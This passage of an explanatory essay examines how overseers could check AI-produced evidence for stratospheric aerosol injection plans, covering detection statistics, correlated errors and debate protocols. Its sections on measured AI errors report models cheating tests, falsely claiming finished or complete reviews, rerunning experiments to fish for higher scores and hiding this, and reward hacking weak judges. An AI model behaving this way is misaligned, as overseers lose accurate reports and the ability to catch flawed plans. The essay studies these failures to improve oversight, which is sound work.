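Suppose the cooling is 0.02°C per year and the yearly scatter is 0.1°C, a plausible figure for the global average. Then 2σ/b is 10, n³ must be at least 1,200, and detection takes about 11 years. In a region where the scatter is 0.5°C, 2σ/b is 50, n³ must be at least 30,000, and detection takes about 31 years.

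These figures are optimistic. When the true trend is exactly twice its standard error, the estimate will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. The formula also leaves out correlation from one year to the next. Warm years tend to follow warm years, so each additional year provides less new information. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the answer.

| Assumption | Years needed if σ = 0.1°C | Years needed if σ = 0.5°C |
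|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 11 | 31 |
| 80% chance of detection instead of 50% | 13 | 39 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring years | 15 | 45 |
| Cooling twice as fast | 7 | 20 |

The last row shows that an overseer can get an answer sooner by approving a stronger intervention, but a stronger intervention would also do more harm if the plan turned out to be wrong.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that the cooling can be measured directly. The cooling is the difference between the observed temperature and what it would have been without SAI. If a programme holds the temperature steady while emissions continue, the temperature record will look flat, and the evidence of success will depend on a model's estimate of the warming that did not happen.

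People may judge an intervention before there is enough data to show whether it is working. *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment* (Keys, Barnes and colleagues, 2022) examined ten simulations of the same SAI programme, which began in 2035 and aimed to hold global warming at 1.5°C. The simulations differed only in their starting conditions, so the differences in their results came from natural variability. Global temperatures stabilised, but between 10% and 55% of the world's population, depending on the simulation, lived in places that warmed by more than 0.1°C per decade during the first ten years. The paper counted this as a "perceived failure".

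In one simulation, Beijing warmed before SAI began in 2035 and did not warm in the decade after, as the programme's supporters would hope. In another, the city cooled before SAI began and then warmed. In a third, it warmed throughout. Residents in the second case might understandably conclude that the programme had caused the warming.

Keys and colleagues used only one model and one deployment scenario, and they acknowledge that ten runs are too few to rule out a weak local effect of SAI itself. They also inferred people's perceptions from temperature trends rather than surveys. But whatever the exact percentages, chance local warming could make a working intervention look like a failure, and they note that ambitious emission cuts could face the same problem. A proposer could blame local warming on chance whether or not its plan was sound, and ten years of local data would often not be enough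 for an overseer to tell if that explanation was right. It would help to make the proposer state beforehand which observations, by what date, would count against its forecast.

### Volcanic eruptions and comparisons between models

Large volcanic eruptions are the closest thing to a full-scale test of stratospheric aerosol injection. They show that sulfate in the stratosphere cools the surface, and researchers can check whether a climate model reproduces that cooling. Waxman and colleagues also use the eruptions to propose a safety limit, which is that injection should warm the tropical lower stratosphere by no more than 1.5°C. That is comparable to the warming after the eruptions of Pinatubo and El Chichón.

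However, the warming after those eruptions was brief, while SAI might maintain it for decades. An eruption adds material once, whereas a programme would keep adding it to an existing layer of particles, where new sulfate can make the old particles larger and less effective. The ocean also has little time to respond to an eruption. If the surface temperature adjusts with a time constant of four years, one year of steady forcing produces only about 22% of the cooling that the same forcing would eventually cause.

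Eruptions are also a poor guide to what happens in a small plume. O’Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, note that scientists lack observations of stratospheric sulfate at scales much smaller than a major eruption, which are the scales at which particles from an aircraft would form and grow. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* therefore includes teams that could take measurements quickly after a future eruption. Their measurements would improve the data, but nobody can choose when or where a volcano erupts, or how much it releases.

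Comparing climate models is another partial substitute for a full-scale test. In several generations of models, dimming the Sun by the same percentage everywhere cools the tropics too much and the poles too little. Reviewers have good reason to trust this result because they can understand its cause. The tropics receive the most sunlight, so an equal percentage cut removes the most energy there. The models also produce similar cooling patterns when researchers give them the same distribution of aerosol.

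Climate models disagree on regional rainfall, stratospheric heating and ozone. O'Loughlin and Visioni attribute much of this to processes too small for the models' grids, such as particles colliding and sticking together, which each modelling group approximates in its own way. Gruener estimates that about 40% of the disagreement over cooling per tonne comes from how the particles form and grow. Comparing models can therefore help researchers decide what to measure next, but it cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

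### When a small field experiment is worth doing

Small outdoor experiments could improve the approximations that drive these disagreements. O'Loughlin, a philosopher of science, and Visioni, a climate scientist, offer a way to decide which experiments are worthwhile. They assume that SAI research as a whole should continue. They begin with a risk register, a chart that ranks each uncertainty by how likely scientists are to be wrong about it and how much an error would matter. They then ask whether the experiment is scientifically rigorous, safe, useful and transparent.

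They apply this to three examples. One, based on SCoPEx, would measure how a new material such as calcium carbonate reacts in the stratosphere. It does well on the register because little is known about the reactions and a large loss of ozone would be serious. But its sponsors would still have to show that the reactions could not be measured in a laboratory and that climate modellers would use the results. Another would release sulfate above marine clouds to see how falling particles affect them. It does poorly because it would probably only slightly change estimates of how much sulfate SAI needs.

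In the remaining example, which is hypothetical, researchers would release 1,000 kg of sulfur dioxide in the polar stratosphere using three different technical setups, after earlier studies had shown that the method of release strongly affects whether the plume spreads. This is a small amount compared with the more than 100,000 kg of sulfate that the 2014 Holuhraun eruption in Iceland released into the lower atmosphere within a few hours. O'Loughlin and Visioni consider the experiment useful and safe, but expect many people to see it as a trial run for deployment.

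In a 2025 letter to *The Guardian* about a British research programme, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann argued that nobody had shown that field trials could answer the important questions about sustained deployment, and that even small trials could develop technology for someone else to use. O'Loughlin and Visioni reply that the trials have the narrower purpose of improving parts of climate models. They accept that small experiments cannot resolve most large-scale uncertainties, including how stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would affect the monsoons.

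The two sides therefore agree on much of the science but disagree about whether an experiment can improve a model without also making deployment easier. O'Loughlin and Visioni try to avoid aiding deployment by excluding "feasibility tests", which examine whether the equipment works. This works for some experiments, such as measuring a reaction rate, which does little to help anyone build a fleet of aircraft. But their polar example would compare release systems as well as improve models, so the knowledge that makes it scientifically valuable would also help someone deploy SAI. Pierrehumbert and Mann's concern is serious in that case, and a promise to use the results only for modelling would not bind other readers.

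Reflective's roadmap estimates how much such work could achieve. After two to three years of modelling, laboratory studies and other preparation, researchers would release a total of roughly 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide to study how particles form. This phase would last four to eight years and reduce the uncertainty about cooling per tonne by about 25%. Researchers would then use a larger, sustained release to test how winds carry the particles around the globe, bringing the total reduction in uncertainty to about two-thirds. The whole program would take at least ten years and cost at least $370 million, with a review between the outdoor phases and another before any deliberate cooling.

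These are forecasts by an organisation that works on SAI, and Gruener acknowledges that they become less precise for the later phases. They concern the amount of cooling per tonne, and reviewers could not use a better estimate of that to determine whether a particular region's rains will fail. In the roadmap, observers begin comparing the actual effects of cooling with the predictions only in the final phase, once the cooling has started.

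### New ways to measure the effects

Better instruments could make some claims testable at small scale. Reflective expects to need one and a half to two years to develop devices for tracking a plume in the stratosphere, and its roadmap also includes new observing systems that could take three to eight years. Without such instruments, a small release could disperse before researchers had learned much from it.

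Stardust proposes putting markers in its particles. According to *Composite sub-micron solid particles engineered to enable safe, controllable, efficient, and practical SAI* (2026), the particles can carry a marker in their core, shell or silica material. If each batch had its own marker, a researcher who collected a particle could tell when and where it was released and compare its journey with the model's prediction. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026), Kushnir and three co-authors argue that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools that any decision would need. Kushnir also co-wrote Stardust's safety proposal, and the argument supports the company's product.

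Marking the particles has merit regardless of who profits from it, because ordinary sulfate from an aircraft mixes with sulfate from volcanoes and other sources, and a marked particle would be much easier to trace. Researchers could then use relatively small releases to test claims about how the particles travel, and markers might help inspectors identify whose particles they had found. Markers could not show that the particles had caused a drought, because that would require knowing how much rain would have fallen without the particles.

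## Why errors in AI-generated evidence can escape reviewers

Nobody can test a forecast of how a cooling programme will affect the monsoon before the programme begins, so overseers have to judge the evidence that the proposer gives them. Careful reviewers may miss an error in it even when the AI system is not trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, make the most detailed case for this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Their paper is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

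One leading proposal is to have AI agents do more and more of this research. The agents would gather evidence about the next, more capable AI system and combine it into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developers release the system, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume the agents are not sabotaging the work, and ask how the assessment could still be badly wrong.

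### Errors in single studies and in combining them

A research task is hard to supervise when it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Proving a theorem has clear criteria. Many "fuzzy" tasks lack them but are still easy for people to check. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down a rule for it. Adding more reviewers would help if they made only random mistakes, but it does not help when they all tend to make the same mistake.

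Researchers cannot safely release a powerful AI system to see whether it does harm, so they test it in artificial settings and use this indirect evidence to judge how it would behave in the world. An agent trained on flawed human judgements of such evidence will tend to repeat the flaws, and reviewers with the same blind spots will approve its work. Bowkis and colleagues call this an output-level failure.

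Errors can also escape reviewers when studies are combined. If ten papers each find the new system safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, a mistake in that theory would undermine all ten. Even if each paper were correct within its stated uncertainty, an assessment that treated them as independent would be far too confident.

Human researchers make both kinds of error, but these errors may be harder to spot in AI research for five reasons. Developers train AI systems to produce work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones judges miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. Agents that share training data and methods also tend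 to make the same errors. AI agents can produce far more research than people can, which gives reviewers less time for each study and more hidden connections to trace. Finally, some arguments may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

In most fields, further research eventually exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment research it might come too late, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

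### How far the argument applies to climate plans

Bowkis and colleagues do not discuss geoengineering, so applying their argument to SAI is an inference. The closest parallel, and the point that matters most to them, is that neither field has a safe trial at full scale. Overseers of an SAI plan have to use climate models, past eruptions and small experiments to judge a programme lasting decades. That judgement is hard to supervise because there is no agreed rule for how much a model's success in reproducing the brief cooling after Pinatubo should raise confidence in its rainfall forecast for 2070. Separate pieces of climate evidence can also share hidden faults. Most searches for an optimal SAI strategy have used the same American climate model, so a fault in how it represents clouds could affect nearly all of them.

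The analogy is weaker in other respects. Climate science has well-tested physical theory and long records of observations that no AI system produced. A reviewer who knows roughly how much sunlight the particles would reflect can estimate the global cooling without trusting the proposer. No comparable theory predicts how an AI system that passes its tests will behave after release. A scheming AI system might also behave differently when tested, which the atmosphere does not do.

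The argument is therefore weak against a claim about average global cooling, which physics, observations of volcanic eruptions and several climate models all support. It is much stronger against a claim about rainfall in one region over several decades, because the models disagree and reviewers have to rely heavily on judgement.

### Twenty studies with the weight of two

Averaging studies doesn't cancel the errors they share. Suppose a proposer submits 20 studies of how its plan would change monsoon rainfall, and each estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the 20 estimates has a typical error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 points.

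Now suppose that the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For n studies, the typical error of the average becomes:

10 × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

The average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent studies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty studies with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent studies. The typical error of their average is about 7.2 points, compared with 2.2 if all 20 were independent. Adding studies of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would raise the effective number for the same 20 studies to 6.9.

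Reviewers could easily miss an error shared by all 20 estimates, because it moves them in the same direction and doesn't affect the differences between them. The estimates would typically scatter by about 7 points around their average. A reviewer who treated them as independent would divide 7 by √20 and report an uncertainty of 1.6 points, less than a quarter of the true figure.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. The actual correlation between errors would be difficult to estimate for a real set of climate studies, but researchers have measured it for panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so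 the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Using only one model from each company did not help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The effective number of votes was between 2.2 and 2.5 across three sets of questions, while Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have had between 4.0 and 5.8.

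These were short language questions, and several of the models are now old, so the exact numbers may not apply to reviews of climate research. But newer models will not necessarily do better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A government that asked several AI systems to review an SAI plan could get the same wrong answer from all of them.

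### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Suppose the proposer claims that its plan has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability also has to include the chance that the argument is flawed:

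P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe is 1% likely if it is, then:

P(catastrophe) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The risk is about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times what the proposer claimed, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the proposer refined its calculation and lowered the claimed risk to one in a billion, the total would hardly change, but halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

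A 1% chance of a flaw seems realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. The probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the 1% used for it here is only an illustration.

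Experts missed a flaw in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, even though the question was whether its collisions could destroy the Earth. The safety case relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger.

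A second argument for safety can greatly reduce the risk if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed. If they fail independently, both will be flawed only once in 10,000 cases, and the total risk falls to about two in a million. If the second is flawed half the time when the first is, the total risk falls only to about one in 20,000. A second climate model that uses the same treatment of particles as the first may therefore add much less reassurance than an independent model would.

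A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than claimed, but a one-in-a-million estimate has far more room to rise than to fall. One could also object that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

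SAI is harder than the pencil example because either choice could plausibly lead to harm. Refusing a plan leaves people exposed to more warming, and an argument that they will cope with it could also be flawed. An overseer who uses the formula to question the case for cooling should also apply it to the case for refusing.

### Measured errors in AI research

In recent tests, AI agents made misleading claims about their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite results that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. Most real tasks are possible, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. But a government could easily ask for something impossible without realising it, such as a plan that cools every region without reducing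 rainfall anywhere.

Agents also make false claims about tasks they could have completed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, including code and mathematical proofs, and report what they had covered. The files fitted within each model's working memory, and the instructions did not encourage cheating. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

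The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the five review tasks to be demanding, so the rates may be lower on simpler work. More capable models sometimes read more of the files, but they were no more likely to disclose that they had left some unread.

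In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test that was closer to original science. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), researchers gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised processors and told them to invent a better way of training AI. They compared the results with a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. After adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training, the researchers found that it achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

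Fable 5 and Sol both reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance alone would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, which would make the problem harder to catch by reading them.

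This was one task and two models, but the same trick would work well with climate simulations. Chance alone made Beijing warm in some of the SAI simulations by Keys and colleagues and not in others. A proposer that ran many simulations and reported only the most favourable ones could make a plan look safer for a particular city without stating anything false. Reviewers would need a complete record of the runs to detect this, because the final report would not show the omitted runs. A trial at Carnegie Mellon University also suggests that reviewers need more than the final paper. Reviewers there found integrity problems in 114 of 135 AI-written papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

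### How well reviewers judge research

An overseer could ask another AI system to review the plan, but current models are poor at some of the judgements involved. In 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton, working with Anthropic, tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Their paper, *TASTE*, used 92 pairs in which one researcher had a strong and confident preference, and estimates that other experts would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. Some models changed their answers substantially when the two proposals appeared in reverse order.

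The experts did not agree with each other very consistently either. When they first rated the proposals on their own, their preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings, agreement rose to 68% for the judgements in which they had strong confidence, but it did not rise for the others. The study did not measure whether the research would have succeeded, so the experts could also have agreed on the wrong proposal. It still suggests that a panel of specialists may have no settled view to check an AI system's judgement against.

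Reviewers may also trust AI-written work too easily. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people under pressure to review large amounts of it quickly will catch fewer mistakes. This problem is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In one experiment cited by Smyth and colleagues, training on human feedback made models better at convincing their evaluators without a matching improvement in correctness. In another, a more assertive tone made answers seem more factual than they were. Both effects could lead reviewers to overrate a confident, well-written SAI plan.

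Some evidence also comes from real peer review. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the company GPTZero found more than 50 invented claims in papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, and that several human reviewers had missed them. This count is a weak basis for estimating how often reviewers miss invented claims, because it leaves out the ones they caught. None of these studies tested government officials. Officials might be more cautious about changing the climate than a busy reviewer is about accepting a paper, but they would usually know less about the subject.

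### Human science has the same faults

People also make mistakes, share assumptions and exaggerate their results. In 1954, American scientists tested a nuclear bomb called Castle Bravo, expecting an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The scientists were leading experts working with well-understood physics, and they knew the stakes were high. A human-written SAI plan could contain a similar mistake, and the flawed-argument formula would apply equally to it.

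The reply is a good argument against rejecting a plan just because an AI system wrote it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has these faults, but claim that AI errors are likely to be harder to find. There is still little evidence for that comparison. Kohli's estimate that human panels are more independent than AI panels supports it, but only for short language questions. The studies of misleading reports did not give human researchers the same tasks, so they cannot show whether AI agents overstate their work more often than humans do, or by how much.

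AI systems are also getting much better at finding errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on papers that evaluate public policies. The best checker found 99% of the errors in July 2026, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier. With checkers that good, AI-written research could end up with fewer ordinary mistakes than human research. However, the test used single errors of types that the researchers had already listed. A checker that can find a wrong number in a table may still miss a mistaken assumption about clouds shared by 20 climate studies, especially if it learned the same assumption.

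In human science, rival groups also spend years repeating one another's work with different methods, and some of them would like to prove the others wrong. This safeguard depends little on how careful each scientist is. An AI system could produce 20 studies of an SAI plan before an independent group had repeated even one. Governments could wait for those groups to catch up, but the planet would keep warming in the meantime.

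## Ways to check claims that reviewers cannot test themselves

Overseers who cannot test a forecast or wait for rival scientists to repeat the work have two options left. They can have other AI systems probe the claim, or they can find out how far the system that made it can be trusted.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another AI system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018. One debater states an answer and its main reasons. The opponent picks the reason that looks weakest and explains what is wrong with it. The first debater defends that reason in more detail, the opponent attacks one of the details, and they continue until their disagreement is small enough for the judge to check. Whoever is right about that small point wins the debate. If developers train the debaters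 to win, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the second disputes a single step, and their disagreement narrows to which version of a library the program uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

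In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer while the judge asks it questions. This is roughly how a minister uses an adviser. The method's weakness is that the judge has to think of the right questions without an opponent to suggest them.

Consultancy can still produce strong evidence if the judge can run checks that work whether or not the AI is honest. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict will fail the check at least 1% of the time. Each further random check that the schedule passes adds to the evidence that it has no conflicts.

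Parts of an SAI plan suit this approach. Suppose the proposer reports the results of 200 climate simulations, and a reviewer reruns 30 of them, chosen at random. If the proposer misreported 10% of the results, the reviewer has less than a 5% chance of missing all of them. But under the rule that Zhang and colleagues use, one failed check means rejection, so a reviewer who wrongly fails 1% of accurate results would reject an honest proposer about a quarter of the time. The forecast is much harder to check this way, because nobody knows how likely any question is to expose a false claim about the monsoon.

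### A dispute about rain in the Sahel

An invented example shows how a debate could narrow a climate forecast. Suppose the proposer of a plan claims that rainfall in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, will not decrease. One reason the proposer gives is that the plan cools both hemispheres equally. The tropical rain belt tends to shift towards the warmer hemisphere, so equal cooling should leave it roughly in place.

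An opposing AI accepts the physics but disputes the assumption that the two hemispheres will keep cooling equally. It argues that a volcanic eruption in the far north would add particles to the Northern Hemisphere and push the rain south, away from the Sahel. The proposer replies that its controller would quickly cut the northern injections to compensate. The opponent answers that the plan's own settings prevent a quick cut by limiting any change to 5% a year.

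The judge now only has to open the settings file and check whether it contains that limit. If it does, the proposer loses because its argument no longer supports its claim, although the rains might still hold if there is no eruption. If the limit is not there, the proposer wins, but this shows only that this particular attack failed. A weaker opponent might never have thought of the volcano, so the reliability of the verdict depends on the opponent's skill.

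In theory, the judge needs to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any calculation a circuit of s logic gates can perform, the judge has to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or yes-or-no facts. For a calculation with a billion gates, that is about 33 bits. The result assumes that the debaters never miss a winning move, but real debaters sometimes will.

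### False arguments that are too large to refute

An honest debater may know that an argument is false but be unable to find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this problem with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime, so they know a factor exists, but no known method lets them find it in a reasonable time. The honest debater has to guess which range to challenge and will usually guess wrong. The dishonest debater can then split the challenged range into smaller ones and repeat the trick.

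An error in a monsoon forecast could similarly be hard to find if the forecast rested on thousands of small assumptions about clouds, winds and soils. An opponent might have good reason to doubt the forecast, because similar ones had failed before, but be unable to say which assumption was wrong.

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025 gives the opponent an easier job. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and it gains more the further off the estimate is in that direction.

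Suppose one part in four is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 25% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is wrong by only 25 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next two levels, the error shrinks to about 6 points and then to less than 2. The prover therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw neither AI can find.

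Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, avoid losing to a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. Their bound on the extra computation grows about eightfold with each additional part, so the guarantee is useful only when each claim splits into a few parts. They also prove that an honest prover can win if the AI can answer every part correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. Specifically, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

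If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies find that it works, one wrong study is enough, and ρ is 50. The protocol rejects a true claim if the only available arguments for it are this fragile, because it cannot distinguish them from false arguments. Stability is also easy to define wrongly. The paper's original version did so, which led to an error in its main theorem that three of its authors later corrected.

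*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same kinds of problem. The opponent can win by showing that an argument is too fragile. Otherwise, it picks a part at random to challenge, with probabilities suited to the argument's structure. If the claim is false, the chance of picking a false part is at least 1/ρ at each level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can recognise, and 200 debates would catch the lie about 96% of the time. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging almost a million small claims.

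This guarantee applies to each individual question, whereas the 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems without more information about how human judgement works.

Both protocols assume that the judge's verdicts on the smallest points are correct. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that when developers use debate for training, each wrong verdict can lead to several mistakes in what the AI learns, at least in some of the problems they construct.

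Under these rules, an argument for SAI that relied on seven of thirteen climate models would probably lose as too fragile, while one that relied on two thirds of a large set of models could win. But if all the models represented clouds with the same error and neither debater knew about it, the opponent could keep checking models at random and never find it.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

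In two recent experiments, people became more accurate after reading a debate between AIs, but not after a consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued both sides in the debates and also acted as the consultant, with a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked non-experts about ten little-known developments in science and technology. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

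| Subject | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Little-known science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In a study by Rahman and colleagues, about half of the participants who started with the right answer changed their minds when a consultant argued for the wrong one. An official who questions a single AI system about a stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) plan faces much the same danger of being talked out of a correct judgment.

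The debates helped, but they did not make people reliable. In Carro and colleagues' study, people still chose the wrong one of two answers 42% of the time after the debate. A weighted vote among several judges did somewhat better, at 65% correct. Discussion among judges was risky when the judges were similar, because outnumbered members who were right gave way more often than outnumbered members who were wrong. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

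Results for AI judges are less consistent. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) helps explain why debate works for some AI judges and not others. The experiment tested pairs of stronger and weaker models on 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of the stronger model critiqued the solution and could agree or disagree with it, and the weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike in many earlier experiments, no AI had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong.

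Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the other two pairings. In one of those, judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves in 67–82% of the consultancies the researchers reviewed, but in only 16–31% of the debates. The critic's presence seems to have made the judge less careful.

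Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. This suggests that an overseer with little time could ask one capable critic for its best objection and then check that objection properly. They caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Their tasks also had known answers, and it is unclear whether the result carries over to less clear-cut questions such as a rainfall forecast.

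Training an AI by rewarding it for convincing a judge may also teach it to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that decided its rewards. When the model trained without a critic, its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the model trained on rewards from an automatic answer checker.

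This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer critiques, which the judge tended to favour. Kenton and colleagues think debaters trained without such restrictions will probably learn to exploit the judge. They acknowledge that the limit can also prevent a critic from explaining its objection properly. A good objection to a rainfall forecast, for example, could easily need more than 150 words.

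### How success falls as the capability gap grows

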